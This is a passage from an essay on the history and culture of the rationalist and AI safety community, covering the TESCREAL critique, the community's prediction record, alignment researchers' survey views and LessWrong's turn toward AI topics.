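Some scholars object to the ideas behind the field more than to how its members behave. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a DAIR page introducing the paper, they ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task, became such a dominant goal.

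Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people who want to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI, because people can work out safety procedures for such systems.

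The early AI risk community had transhumanist roots. Yudkowsky found his first allies on the extropians list, and in 1999 his Singularitarians wanted to bring about superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. But other people came to worry about AI by a different route. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Even if everyone who worried about AI had been a transhumanist, that would not show whether the machines are dangerous.

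A movement's origins can help explain its blind spots. Wikipedia quotes Gideon Lewis-Kraus of *The New Yorker*, who wrote that rationalists had "given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas", including scientific racism. Rationalists usually reply that it is better to discuss and refute a vile idea than to let it gain the appeal of forbidden knowledge. The principle is reasonable, but the people these ideas insult have to sit through the discussion, and some of them leave. Yudkowsky himself did not follow the principle when he banned Roko's argument.

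The two sides are closer on what to do about AGI than their language suggests. Roughly two thirds of the researchers in the AE Studio survey seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. The two sides disagree more about whether safety researchers should help to build AI in the meantime. Respondents generally rejected the claim that safety work and making AI more capable are mutually exclusive, and some of them worked for companies that build AI. Gebru and Torres would see this as an example of safety language serving those who build AI.

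### Early because it was unusual

Defenders of the community can point out that it took AI risk seriously long before most institutions did. Yudkowsky founded the Institute in 2000, and the British government set up an AI safety institute in 2023. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025) credits rationalists and effective altruists with the first significant efforts to build the field. It judges that they did a pretty good job overall but acknowledges that others have doubts.

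Brennan connects this success to the same habits that caused trouble elsewhere, since people who want better results than everyone else have to do something different. Rationalists also took COVID-19 seriously while others were still saying that masks did not work. In Brennan's view, they have been right most clearly about events in the outside world, and much less so about human nature.

A fair assessment also has to count the community's wrong predictions, because a group that considers many strange ideas will be right about some of them by luck. Dan Clemmensen wrongly predicted a Singularity by 2006. LessWrong's readers later guessed too late. Their median guess for the Singularity was 2090 in 2014, and by 2023 it was 2040. They were early to worry about AI, but most of them were as surprised as other people by how quickly it improved. The worry itself is harder to attribute to luck, because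 the early members gave detailed reasons for it and worked on it for years while most experts ignored them.

### Where the imprint has faded

Most alignment researchers no longer do the kind of work the Institute recruited for. The researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what AI models can do, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside them. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical approaches, such as provably safe designs. MIRI had hired Soares, Garrabrant and the others mainly to do theory. More than half of the respondents also wanted the field to draw on more disciplines, although they expected their colleagues to be less keen.

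The range of employers has also widened. The AE Studio respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University and Dalhousie University, among others. These employers can hire people trained in ordinary machine learning who have never read the Sequences. The old channels also bring a smaller share of newcomers into effective altruism. Longterm Wiki reports that 31% of respondents to a 2014 survey of effective altruists had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, a far larger share than any single source had among the newcomers of 2020.

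CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, draws a different conclusion from the spread of employers. In announcing a talk on the field's culture, it argues that community members will keep influencing the debate about AI because they now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Both conclusions can be right. If a field of 100 people, 70 of them from the old community, grows to 1,000, with 200 from the community, the community's share falls from 70% to 20% but its numbers nearly triple. Its members have also had longer to reach senior jobs.

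LessWrong itself has changed in the opposite direction, from a temporary ban on discussing AI when it opened to a heavy focus on AI alignment by 2023. A survey that year asked whether this change had been good for the world, and the average answer was 6.7 out of 10. Respondents named the AI posts among both the best and the worst things about the site, and one feature they requested was a button to hide them all.
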